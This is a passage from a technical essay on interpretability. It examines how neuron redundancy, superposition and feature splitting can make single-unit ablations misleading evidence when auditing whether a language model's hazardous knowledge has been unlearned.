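The most detailed recent evidence on redundancy among neurons comes from Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They searched Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model Meta released in 2024, for groups of neurons that work together, and they did so without deciding beforehand what the groups should do.

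They ran ten million prompts through the model, mostly educational web pages, Wikipedia articles and mathematical text. For each prompt, they scored the MLP neurons at the last token by multiplying the size of each neuron's activation by the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top prediction. This score estimates how much the neuron affects that prediction. They kept the top five neurons in each layer and linked pairs that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict. They then used a standard clustering algorithm to divide the graph into groups at six levels of coarseness. They set aside 17 "always-on" neurons, which ranked near the top on a large share of prompts, and dropped groups of more than 128 neurons.

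Three tests then used another ten million prompts. Each one zeroed some activations at the last token and measured the KL divergence from the model's normal next-token probabilities.

| Test | Neurons ablated | Required KL |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The group | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All other MLP neurons in the same layers, except always-on ones | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All MLP neurons in those layers, except always-on ones | At least 0.7 |

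The experimenters included the layer test because some layers hardly matter on some prompts. Any group would look sufficient in such a layer, since the prediction would survive without that layer. They also allowed a group to pass in only some of its layers.

For 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one group passed all three tests in at least one layer. The figure fell to 8.7% when a group had to pass in at least four layers, and to 3.3% for at least twelve. As a baseline, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between groups within each layer. In a smaller run with one million prompts, the shuffled groups covered about 3% of prompts and the real ones 9.9%. The real groups are clearly not an accident, but shuffled groups match roughly a third of their coverage. Small groups may also be at work in the roughly 90% of prompts that no group covered, because the search could have missed them.

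The group that promotes vowels after "an" has six neurons in six different layers. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the six gave a median KL of 4.99, while removing six random neurons changed almost nothing. Those six layers contain 86,016 neurons, and keeping only the group and four always-on neurons preserved the prediction well, with a median KL of 0.053.

To see how the six neurons work together, the experimenters took 100 prompts on which the group passes the tests and tried all 64 combinations of keeping or removing each one. They kept the other MLP neurons in those layers switched off, except the always-on ones.

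| Group members removed | Mean KL |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06–0.07 |
| The layer-14 and layer-5 neurons | 0.65 |
| The layer-14, layer-5 and layer-12 neurons | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Together these neurons are responsible for nearly the whole effect, but someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that none of them matters. The rule about minimal sufficient sets explains why. If we count the behaviour as preserved when KL stays below 0.5, no neuron is sufficient alone, since even the strongest, in layer 14, gives 0.68. That neuron is sufficient when paired with any of four others, and the layer-5 and layer-12 neurons are sufficient as a pair without it, with a KL of about 0.2. No neuron belongs to every pair, so removing one neuron can't disable them all. Removing both the layer-14 and layer-5 neurons disables every pair, and the behaviour fails by this standard.

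This is close to the overdetermination that Mueller couldn't find an example of in 2024. It doesn't quite prove that all six neurons are simultaneous causes, because they lie in successive layers, and a later one might respond differently once an earlier one is ablated.

Another group behaves differently. Its seven neurons copy names from earlier in the text, such as a filename the prompt has already mentioned. Under the same conditions, removing one particular neuron in layer 23 raises KL from 0.05 to 7.37. Every sufficient subset of this group apparently needs that neuron, so a single ablation is enough to identify it. The same ablation might have less effect in the intact model, where the other neurons in those layers are also running.

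Testing pairs instead of single neurons quickly becomes expensive. The 86,016 neurons in the six layers of the "an" group form

86,016 × 86,015 / 2 ≈ 3.7 billion

pairs, and each has to run on many prompts. Even that search might not find the group, since the most damaging pair within it gives 0.65, just under the study's own threshold of 0.7. There are about 106 trillion triples. Shilov and colleagues found the group by a shortcut, looking for neurons that are influential on the same prompts, and this requires a behaviour that shows up in the output. An auditor of an unlearned model usually has no such behaviour to start from.

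It's also unclear how closely these groups resemble hazardous knowledge. A language model sorted the groups by function and classified 42.3% as completing common phrases. It classified only 3.7% as retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic and copying as well as factual recall.

### Removing several parts at once

Redundancy can hide a unit's importance even when nothing in the network adjusts to the ablation. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, shows this for an idealised network that answers A or B by adding up contributions:

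s(x) = b + c₁(x) + c₂(x) + … + c_k(x)

Each part i of the model, such as an attention head or an MLP, adds a contribution c_i to the score s, and the answer is A if s is positive and B if it is negative. Khemais compares ablation with patching, which replaces a part's contribution on one input with its contribution on another. If x_A is an input that should get answer A and x_B is one that should get answer B, patching part i from x_A into x_B changes the score of x_B by c_i(x_A) − c_i(x_B). Ablating part i changes that score by −c_i(x_B), and knowing either change does not put a bound on the other.

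Take three parts that each contribute 1 on x_A and −0.5 on x_B, with b = 0.5. The original scores are 3.5 and −1.

| What happens to x_B | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | B |
| Ablate any one part | −0.5 | B |
| Patch any one part from x_A | 0.5 | A |
| Ablate all three parts | 0.5 | A |

Patching any one of the three parts can flip the answer, but ablating any one alone does not. Ablating all three gives both inputs a score of 0.5, so the network can't tell them apart. Khemais calls this a collapse. According to the theory, both inputs end up at the average of their original scores if and only if the removed contributions cancel out over the two inputs and everything left contributes equally to both. The example meets only the second requirement, so the two scores are equal, but at 0.5 rather than the original average of 1.25.

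Khemais then trained small transformers on a recall task in which a marker indicated whether to look up the displayed key directly or translate it into another key first. In one network, patching a single MLP output flipped 85% of the answers, but ablating the weights that feed that output still left 57% of answers correct. This part of the network therefore seemed more important when patched than when ablated.

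Another network behaved like the exclusive-or example. Ablating one attention head made it give the wrong reading on 93% of the inputs that needed no translation. Also ablating the MLP in the same layer restored its accuracy on those inputs to 99.7%, but the network then failed on 97.7% of the inputs that did need translation. Removing more units can therefore restore a behaviour in a trained network, so an auditor can't rule this out.

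The additive theory became less accurate as the parts interacted more strongly, with a rank correlation of −0.83 over 39 ablations. In 14 of these, Khemais had initially found a clear threshold of interaction strength separating the cases where the theory could be trusted from those where it couldn't. Nine of the 39 ablations didn't fit that threshold, so auditors have no known cut-off for deciding when the additive theory applies.

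### Refuting removal and confirming it

An ablation that does have an effect can be strong evidence that a concept was not removed. Suppose an unlearned model fails every question about nerve agents, and setting one neuron to zero makes it answer them correctly. Neither the questions nor the ablation supplies the answers, so the model must have kept the knowledge. Recovery on this one set of questions is enough to refute the claim that the knowledge is gone, regardless of how many other copies there are, whether the auditor found them, or how the rest of the network responded.

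A selective change in how the model uses the concept is weaker evidence of the same kind. If ablating a neuron alters predictions about nerve agents but not about other chemistry, the model still seems to process the two differently. The auditor then needs to compare it with a control model that was never taught the concept, since that model might also treat unfamiliar chemical names differently. The auditor also needs to retest any promising neuron on fresh prompts, because a test with a false positive rate of one in a thousand will flag about 300 of 300,000 neurons by chance.

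A null result can't do the same work in the other direction, because it depends on all five assumptions at once. That doesn't make it worthless. Suppose the auditor starts out thinking it equally likely that the concept is present or gone. Let d be the probability that the test finds something if the concept is present, and assume no false alarms. After a null result, the probability that the concept is still present is

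(1 − d) / (2 − d)

With d = 0.9 this is about 9%. With d = 0.05 it is about 49%, so the auditor has learned almost nothing. The value of d might be high for a concept stored like the copying behaviour and close to zero for one stored like the rule about "an". An auditor could estimate d by running the test on models that definitely retain the concept, such as ones whose developers deliberately suppressed it. But the estimate would apply to the audited model only if the unlearning method left the knowledge in a similar form.

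### Do researchers really rely on single units?

One could object that nobody uses this test, and for published audits of unlearning that is partly right. The audit of diffusion language models described earlier suppressed latent directions in groups, not one at a time, and none of the work discussed so far concludes from ineffective single ablations that a hazardous concept is gone.

Single-unit tests are common elsewhere, though. Ranadive and colleagues report that nearly all studies of whether class selectivity matters relied on them. Mueller notes that researchers looking for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for some behaviour, often require every member of a circuit to affect the output when ablated. That rule would exclude all six "an" neurons if applied to them one at a time.

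Many automated circuit searches do slightly better. As Hadad and colleagues describe them, these searches test the units in order and, if the behaviour survives without a unit, leave it out from then on. In the two-copy network, such a search removes A1 without any effect, finds that it can't remove A2 without losing the behaviour, and reports A2 as the circuit. This avoids the mistake of finding nothing, but a developer who deleted only that circuit from the original model would leave A1 working.

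Methods that ablate whole groups usually choose the members by scoring units individually, so they can still miss redundant units. When two copies feed a capped sum, for example, a small change in either has no effect, so both get a gradient score of zero and neither enters the group. Mueller recommends also switching units on where they are normally silent, the reverse of ablation. In the two-copy network, this would reveal both A1 and A2, since either can drive the output alone.

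## Superposition: how one concept comes to lie across many units

In the network with two copies of a neuron, each copy carries the whole concept, so switching off both reveals it. But many concepts may have no neuron of their own. A network can represent such a concept as a direction to which hundreds of neurons each contribute a little, and the same neurons also contribute to other directions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to use GPT-4 to explain GPT-2's roughly 307,000 neurons. GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%.

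### Shared neurons and scattered features

Gurnee and colleagues separate three ideas that researchers often confuse. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. A feature has a distributed representation if its direction combines several neurons. A layer is in superposition if it represents more features than it has dimensions. A researcher can establish polysemanticity by studying one neuron and a distributed representation by studying one feature, but has to count the features of a whole layer to establish superposition.

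A feature can lie across several neurons without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents feature A as the direction (0.71, 0.71) and feature B as (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but there is no superposition, because the layer has two dimensions for two features and the features are at right angles. Rotating the axes by 45° would give each feature its own axis. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) compares two small hand-built classifiers, one called monosemantic and the other polysemantic, and notes that the labels would swap if one described the inputs along axes rotated by 45°. Whether a neuron has a single meaning therefore depends partly on which features the researcher treats as basic.

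Superposition can also occur without distribution. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons, each representing one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. That makes 200 features in 100 dimensions, but each feature has exactly one neuron, and later layers can use context to distinguish the two. Ablating one neuron would completely remove its Python feature, along with an unrelated feature of romance novels.

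Superposition always produces polysemantic neurons, because there are more features than neurons, and it usually produces distributed features too. A null result from ablating a single neuron is weaker evidence if the feature is distributed, because each neuron holds only part of it. Polysemanticity makes a positive result harder to interpret, because the ablation may have acted through some other feature.

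A concept can also lie across several neurons because it has several parts. Gurnee and colleagues found individual neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive. They suggest that a network would naturally represent "living female soccer player" by combining these with a neuron for soccer. A body of knowledge such as the biology of dangerous viruses must have many parts, however the network represents it.

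### Room for extra directions

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at exact right angles, but for far more directions that are nearly at right angles. The overlap between two directions of length 1 is their cosine, which is 0 at right angles. If someone picks two directions at random, the cosine is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.016 when d is 4,096. The chance that it exceeds some limit ε in either direction is at most

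2 · e^(−dε²/2)

Now pick N directions at random. They form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair exceeds the limit is below N² · e^(−dε²/2). That is no more than 1 as long as

N ≤ e^(dε²/4)

and a set of N directions that all stay within the limit must therefore exist. With 4,096 dimensions and a limit of 0.1, this guarantees about 28,000 directions. With a limit of 0.2, it guarantees about 6 × 10¹⁷.

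The network also has to read the features back. If the hidden vector h is a sum of feature directions w_j, each multiplied by its feature's value f_j, then reading along the direction of feature i gives

w_i·h = f_i + Σ f_j (w_j·w_i), summed over all j other than i

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. If 40 others are active with value 1 and their directions overlap as random ones would, the interference is typically √(40/4,096), or about 0.1, against a signal of 1. If all 28,000 were active at once, it would be about 2.6, more than twice the signal. Superposition therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning few are active on any one input.

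Sparsity also reduces the interference that is hardest to correct, which occurs when two features, A and B, are present together. When only A is present, a later neuron can use a threshold to ignore the small false reading of B. When both are present, the network has to recognise both without mistaking the combination for an unusually strong A, which Gurnee and colleagues explain is much harder. If each of two independent features appears on 1% of inputs, exactly one appears on 1.98% of inputs and both appear on only 0.01%.

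Pairs of words are an extreme case because a token can't complete two different pairs at once. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that respond to "social security" but mostly not to either word in other pairs. Each neuron also responds to many unrelated inputs, sometimes more strongly. Yet the sum of the three neurons' activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination the researchers observed. Their weight measurements suggest that the first quarter of a model's MLP layers uses considerably more superposition than the rest.

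### The toy model

The standard demonstration comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which trained small networks to squeeze a list of features through a layer with fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them:

h = W · f

f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀ · h + b)

Here f holds the feature values, most of them zero on any given input. Each column of W is one feature's direction in the hidden layer. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so the network reads each feature along the same direction it used to store it. Training minimises the squared reconstruction errors, weighted by each feature's importance. The autoencoder of Samanta and colleagues is a variant with separate weights for storing and reading.

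In the smallest case, two features share one hidden unit, with W = (1, −1) and b = 0. The unit's activation is then f₁ − f₂, and the outputs are ReLU(f₁ − f₂) and ReLU(f₂ − f₁).

| f₁ | f₂ | Hidden unit | Reconstruction of f₁ | Reconstruction of f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The network makes errors only when both features are present, so the errors matter less when the features are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that as the features become rarer, the share of each feature's variation that the ReLU leaves unexplained shrinks towards zero, while any purely linear readout leaves at least half unexplained. An auditor who used a linear formula to recover the values would therefore underestimate how much later layers can recover.

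If both features were present on most inputs, the harm from these collisions would outweigh the benefit of sharing. The network would do better to give the whole unit to the more important feature and drop the other. Gurnee and colleagues summarise the toy results for many features of unequal importance: the most important features get their own dimensions, and the rarer or less important ones share. The features that share are usually ones that seldom appear together.

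Gurnee and colleagues apply this to language models. Detecting Python code matters much more to a model's predictions than knowing a niche fact, so Python may well get its own neuron. By the same reasoning, specialised facts about pathogens, which are rare in ordinary text, are among the least likely to get their own neurons.

A feature can have its own dimension without having its own neuron. As with the residual stream, one can rotate the toy model's hidden layer without changing any output (only the product WᵀW matters), so nothing ties a feature to a particular hidden unit. In an MLP, however, each neuron passes through its own nonlinear function, which makes features more likely to align with individual neurons. Gurnee and colleagues tested this idea on word pairs and found that individual neurons predicted them better than random combinations of neurons did. One to five neurons usually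 stood out for a given pair, but the top 50 in the layer all still predicted it well.

### A hundred weak neurons

Suppose 100 neurons each carry a weak signal about whether a text concerns nerve agents. Each neuron's activation averages 0.3 higher on such texts than on others and varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. In a real network, much of this noise would come from other features represented by the same neuron. A later unit adds up the activations.

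With n neurons, the two kinds of text differ by 0.3n on average. If the noise in each neuron is independent, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of √n. Measured in standard deviations, the separation between the two kinds of text is therefore

0.3n / √n = 0.3√n

If instead every pair of neurons has noise with correlation ρ, the separation is

0.3 · √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

The table shows the effect of removing more and more neurons. The accuracy figures hold for bell-shaped noise, equal numbers of both kinds of text, and a threshold halfway between their averages.

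| Neurons removed | Separation, independent noise | Accuracy, independent noise | Separation, noise correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 93.3% | 0.91 |
| 1 | 2.98 | 93.2% | 0.91 |
| 50 | 2.12 | 85.6% | 0.87 |
| 90 | 0.95 | 68.2% | 0.69 |
| 99 | 0.30 | 56.0% | 0.30 |

With independent noise, removing one neuron causes about one extra error per thousand texts. An auditor could easily miss this or dismiss it as chance, and would get the same result for each of the other 99 neurons. Adding up the losses from 100 separate ablations gives only half the effect of removing all 100 neurons together. Each ablation reduces the separation by 0.015, for a total of 1.5, but removing them all reduces it by 3.00.

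Each neuron here contributes little on its own, whereas in the two-copy network either neuron was enough. Nothing in the network adjusts when one is removed. The later unit averages out noise, and it does this almost as well with 99 neurons as with 100.

Correlated noise makes the neurons even more redundant. Adding neurons doesn't average out the noise they share, so with a correlation of 0.1 the separation can't rise above 0.95, however many neurons there are. All 100 neurons together give a separation of 0.91, less than they would with independent noise, but removing half of them lowers it only to 0.87. An auditor who ablated 50 neurons at once could conclude that they hardly mattered.

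Correlation can also have the opposite effect. Suppose neuron A carries the signal of 0.3 and neuron B carries no signal, but B's noise has a correlation of 0.99 with A's. A later unit can subtract 0.99 times B from A, which cancels most of the noise and gives a separation of

0.3 / √(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 2.13

Ablating B then reduces the separation to 0.30, although B's activation alone carries no information about nerve agents. So neither a large nor a tiny effect from ablating one neuron shows whether that neuron carried the concept.

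### Damage to unrelated features

Shared neurons also complicate ablations that have a clear effect. In the smallest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied, one neuron responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", among many other phrases. Zeroing it to remove one would also affect the other.

Sharing can be hard to spot, even in a neuron that seems to respond to only one concept. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that responded to both paper titles and section titles, with paper titles accounting for less than half of its activations. It still had an F1 score above 0.95 as a detector of paper titles, where F1 combines the rates of missed and false detections and 1 is perfect. The score was high because the test compared paper titles with random text, in which section titles are rare. Ablating this neuron to remove paper titles would have disrupted the network's handling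 of section titles more often than its handling of paper titles.

Damage to other features can make a concept look removed when it is still present. Suppose the 100 weak neurons above carry a model's knowledge of nerve agents, and four of them also carry a feature the model needs to follow the format of multiple-choice questions. Each of the four carries that feature with a strength of 1.5, so together they give it a separation of 1.5 × √4 = 3.00. An experimenter ablates 50 of the 100 neurons, including those four. This removes the format feature, but knowledge of nerve agents still has a separation of 2.12. The model fails the multiple-choice test, and the experimenter could easily conclude that it no longer knows about nerve agents.

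Three controls help interpret a drop in chemistry scores. If scores on harmless questions in the same format also fall, the ablation has damaged something general. If the model fails even when the prompt includes a passage containing the answer, it has lost more than chemistry knowledge. Ablating the same number of random neurons shows how much harm comes from removing that many neurons, whichever they are. But none of these controls guarantees that the target knowledge is gone, because the ablation could instead have damaged a skill needed only for questions about chemistry.

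Even a single neuron may be too coarse a unit for removing some concepts. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider and colleagues (2026) assign concepts to ranges of activation within a neuron and intervene only inside the target concept's range. They report that this manipulated the target concept effectively and did substantially less damage to other concepts and to the model's overall performance than masking whole neurons.

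### The case for neurons

Some recent work argues that neurons are much easier to interpret than this account suggests. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, makes the boldest version of this argument in *Neural networks are already clean* (2026). According to Shilov and colleagues, he proposes that much apparent polysemanticity comes from recursive generalisation across related patterns. If so, some neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things would actually be responding to things that are related in ways people haven't noticed.

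In *Neurons as an interpretable basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, also writing for Goodfire, give evidence of sparse neuron computation in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model larger than most discussed so far. Shilov and colleagues say their short descriptions of neurons can be used to predict when a neuron will activate strongly. That would be a marked improvement on the GPT-2 result, though a description of a neuron's strongest activations can miss its weaker ones.

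Smaller networks offer some support. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) trained MLPs on clustered data and found that a substantial fraction of the active neurons each specialised in a single cluster.

Arora and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers may have underrated neurons because many comparisons with sparse autoencoders used an MLP's output, where the matrix W_out has already mixed the neurons together, instead of the neurons' own activations. On a test of subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, using the activations made the necessary circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method of scoring neurons, about 200 of them were enough. Replacing all the other MLP neurons with their averages preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form, while replacing those 200 instead almost eliminated it.

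They also examined questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method picked out 257 neurons for this question. From these they chose 23 by hand, because their descriptions were especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen constant changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Across 50 questions of this type, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most cases.

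The most detailed evidence on arithmetic comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), in which Llama-3.1-8B answered questions such as which month is six months after August. The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. For the addition it uses 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons, and it uses the same ones for weekdays, hours and plain sums. Separate clusters of these neurons track the sum in repeating cycles of different lengths, such as 2 (odd or even) and 10 (the last digit). To check that months and plain sums share a mechanism, the researchers copied part of the model's internal state from a question about months into a plain sum. The model then gave the number they had predicted (14 for the August question) in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as matches, and it never named a month.

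*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found the same neurons using transcoders. A transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, learns to imitate an MLP's computation using a large set of sparse units. In three transcoders for this model, the only units with strong effects on addition corresponded to Feucht and colleagues' neurons, and ablating their contributions cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. This is good evidence that the neurons' importance is not an artifact of one search method.

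*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) looked for matches between learned units in Gemma2-2B, a small open-weight model, and sememes, which are basic units of human meaning. Near one-to-one matches were rare, but combinations of several units often recovered a sememe. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* summarizes earlier work in which a different activation function raised the share of MLP neurons that people could quickly explain from 35% to 60%, but may have made other features harder to find.

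Most of these findings concern groups of neurons rather than single ones (about 200 for verb agreement and 28 for addition). The six neurons for vowels after "an" in Shilov and colleagues' study share a clear function, but removing any one of them has little effect. Single ablations could therefore fail even in a network where every neuron has a clear meaning, because clear meanings rule out polysemanticity but not redundancy.

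The behaviours studied are also narrow. Verb agreement, sums and state capitals come up often and have exact answers, and Shilov and colleagues suggest this may be why a network would have dedicated neurons for them. None of these studies tested a large body of specialist knowledge. Where a single neuron had a large effect, it often controlled a general operation. The "say a capital" neuron helps the model answer with a capital, but the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas may be stored elsewhere. The addition neurons have a clear function but several uses, so ablating them to remove arithmetic would presumably also damage the model's reasoning about dates and times.

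The best example of a single neuron with a specific effect comes from a small transformer that solves Sudoku puzzles. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained it on step-by-step solutions, after which it filled 98.4% of cells correctly. In the final MLP they found 91 neurons that detect when only one digit is still possible in a particular cell. Of the 81 cells, 71 have one such neuron and 10 have two. On 1,000 boards where two cells each had only one possible digit, they replaced the activation of one cell's neuron or neurons with its average. This lowered the probability of filling that cell correctly by 0.59, while the score for the other cell rose slightly, so the effect was specific to the targeted cell.

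Before the final MLP ran, the model already ranked the correct digit first among the nine options for its cell 98.77% of the time. The neuron adds nearly the same amount to the score of every digit in the cell, so it affects whether the model fills that cell now, not which digit it chooses. An auditor who looked only at the fall in probability might wrongly conclude that ablating the neuron had removed the model's knowledge of the digit. That knowledge comes from earlier layers, which represent whether each digit is already present in each row, column and box. Kniazev and Fijalkow altered the three directions for one digit in a cell's row, column and box so that the digit appeared to be taken. At the layer where this had the largest effect, the model's top choice changed in more than 99% of cases.

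## How concepts split as networks and feature dictionaries grow

Most of the neuron-level evidence so far comes from small models, with eight billion parameters or fewer. Larger networks may represent concepts differently, so a concept that depends on a few units in a small model might depend on many more in a large one. A concept can also split when researchers fit a larger sparse autoencoder to the same network. One broad latent may then give way to several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. If researchers increase the size of both the network and the autoencoder at the same time, they can't tell which change made a concept split.

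### Single neurons in language models of different sizes

Gurnee and colleagues compared seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. For each of more than 100 features, they trained probes on 256 neurons, then on progressively fewer, down to one. If a probe still does well with very few neurons, the model represents the feature sparsely.

Larger models represented features more sparsely on average. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to identify from a few neurons as the models grew, but this hardly changed for parts of speech and compound words. For some of the simplest properties of text, the smallest models had the sparsest representations.

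Gurnee and colleagues think two opposing processes are at work. Models may learn features roughly in order of how much each one improves their predictions, so even a small model would have learned parts of speech, but only a larger one would have a neuron available for a rarer fact. A larger model can also replace one broad feature with several narrower ones. They conjecture, but did not measure, that a larger model might have separate neurons for different kinds of text in capital letters, such as abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. A one-neuron probe for capital letters would then do worse on the larger model.

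A split like this is easy to mistake for superposition, because in both cases one neuron predicts the concept badly and several predict it well. When Gurnee and colleagues probed for athletes, they found neurons for particular sports. Only one of these neurons is active for any given athlete, whereas neurons that share a feature in superposition are active together. (The labels were also less exact than they looked. The neurons responded to almost anything about their sport, and the "hockey" neuron seemed to respond to Canada.)

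They also compared ablations in models of two sizes. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, setting one French neuron to zero raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% on average. In the largest, which has about 524,000 neurons, or 44 times as many, zeroing one neuron raised the loss by 0.2%, one-fortieth as much.

This is consistent with the finding that larger models are sparser on average, because a probe can find a neuron that detects French accurately but that the model hardly relies on when several others do the same job. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a search for the sparsest probe can miss such redundant neurons. A larger model might therefore look easier to audit, because its neurons match concepts better, but show less effect when the auditor ablates one of them. However, two data points about one language are only weak evidence for a general trend.

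More recent experiments have had mixed results. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) looked for neurons selective for the roles that phrases play in a sentence, such as the agent (who did something) or the time, and ablated each role's neurons as a group. The table gives the change in F1 for recognising agents.

| Model size | Change after ablating agent neurons |
|---|---|
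| Tiny | −2.9% |
| Small | −1.9% |
| Base | +1.9% |
| Medium | +14.4% |

The paper attributes the reversal to redundant or interfering representations in the larger models. Redundancy alone would leave the score unchanged, so the 14.4% improvement suggests that the ablated neurons were interfering or that the selection method had picked the wrong ones. The agent effect also weakened with size in GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters. By contrast, ablating neurons for time lowered the score for time at every size, by 2.4% to 4.9%.

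*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) ablated the neurons that mattered most for Chinese in 17 models. In all 17, this hurt predictions of Chinese text significantly more than predictions of English text. But most of the paper's other results depended on the model's size, its family or the method of choosing neurons. With a different way of scoring neurons' importance, the only conclusion that held up was that most models have some locatable language-specific structure.

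Neither of these 2026 studies ablated neurons one at a time. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how the effect of ablating a single neuron changes as models approach the size of today's most capable ones.

### Copies in wide networks

Experiments on image classifiers show more directly what extra neurons can end up doing. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2021) varied the width of standard networks from a quarter to four times the usual size and counted two kinds of dispensable unit. Prunable units can be removed without much change in the network's output. The paper counted them by removing units at random until 20% of the network's answers changed. Redundant units have activations that can be calculated as a weighted sum of other units' activations in the same layer.

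In nearly every setting, doubling the width more than doubled the number of prunable units, redundant units or both. The number of remaining units also grew, but it less than doubled, so a wide network is more than a narrow one with extra prunable or redundant units.

Casper and colleagues prove that redundant units aren't always prunable, using a construction in which copies have large weights of opposite sign. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation u, and the next layer multiplies the first by 5 and the second by −4. The sum is u. Removing the first neuron leaves −4u, and removing the second leaves 5u, so ablating either copy does a lot of damage. Changing only the scale of the random starting weights shifted the balance between prunable and redundant units, so two networks with the same design and training data could respond quite differently to ablation.

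In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021), Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues studied the last hidden layer of image classifiers. They kept a random group of its neurons, set the rest to zero and tested the network without retraining it. Surprisingly small groups were enough to classify almost all the training images correctly.

| Task | Neurons in the layer | Random neurons needed |
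|---|---|---|
| Odd or even handwritten digits | 512 | about 50 |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 512 | about 100 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 1,024 | about 200 |

Any random group of neurons larger than this behaves like a noisy copy of the whole layer, so the layers in the table each contain roughly five to ten copies. The noise in these copies is nearly independent, so ablating one neuron would hardly matter, as in the earlier example of 100 weak neurons.

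Doimo and colleagues found copies of features only in networks that were wide enough to classify every training image correctly and were trained with a penalty on large weights. Language models never predict their training text perfectly, so widening them may still add new features rather than copies of old ones.

So as networks grow, some features move into fewer neurons, some stay as they were, and some probably split or gain copies. Larger networks don't always spread concepts more widely. A common concept such as French is a likely candidate for copying, because even a small model has learned it. Rare knowledge, such as facts about a particular pathogen, might share neurons with many other concepts in a small model and get its own neurons only in a large one. If so, growth would make that knowledge easier to find, at least for a while, but nobody has tested this for hazardous knowledge.

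### Why a sparsity penalty favours narrower latents

A feature dictionary's training objective can cause a concept to split. Suppose a network represents punctuation with a direction p, and adds a direction c at commas and q at question marks. All three have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Suppose also that commas and question marks are equally common and are the only punctuation marks. The activation vector is then p + c at a comma and p + q at a question mark.

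A sparse autoencoder tries to minimise

squared error + λ · (sum of the latents' activations)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Its decoder directions have length 1, since otherwise it could avoid the penalty by making activations small and decoder directions long. The table compares three dictionaries for this network.

| Latents | What they represent | Active at each mark | Sum of activations | Squared error |
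|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly p, with some c and q | 1 | 1.22 | 0.5 |
| 2 | p + c and p + q | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 3 | p, c and q | 2 | 2.00 | 0 |

A dictionary with room for one latent learns a general punctuation latent. Its direction is (2p + c + q)/√6, where p is the direction of the parent punctuation feature and c and q are the directions of its children. The latent includes a little of each child because this reduces the error. Shi and colleagues attribute this merging, known as hedging, to having too few latents for the features. Hedging gets worse as the dictionary shrinks.

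With room for two latents, the autoencoder can remove the error completely by replacing the general latent with one for commas and one for question marks. The penalty rises only from 1.22 to 1.41. A third latent would allow p, c and q to be represented separately, but that would raise the penalty to 2.00 without improving the reconstruction. Training therefore favours keeping the two combined latents and using the third for something unrelated. The network represents punctuation with p throughout, but no latent in the larger dictionaries corresponds to p. Many newer autoencoders limit the number of active latents instead of penalising their activations. This also favours combined latents, because one combined latent counts once towards the limit, while two separate latents count twice.

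Splitting can occur even when there are no narrower features to find. Shi and colleagues describe a demonstration in which Makelov and colleagues generated data from two clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents scored better on the combined objective than the best dictionary with two. Makelov and colleagues also found splitting in GPT-2 small. The model represents which of two positions a name occupies, and the dictionary divided this one fact among at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme.

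Some features may also split because they aren't single directions. Several models place the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions. A dictionary can cover the circle with many latents, each active on a short stretch of it. Shi and colleagues report that Bhalla and colleagues (2026) found that the reconstruction of such curved features in Llama-3.1-8B kept improving long after the latents outnumbered the dimensions involved.

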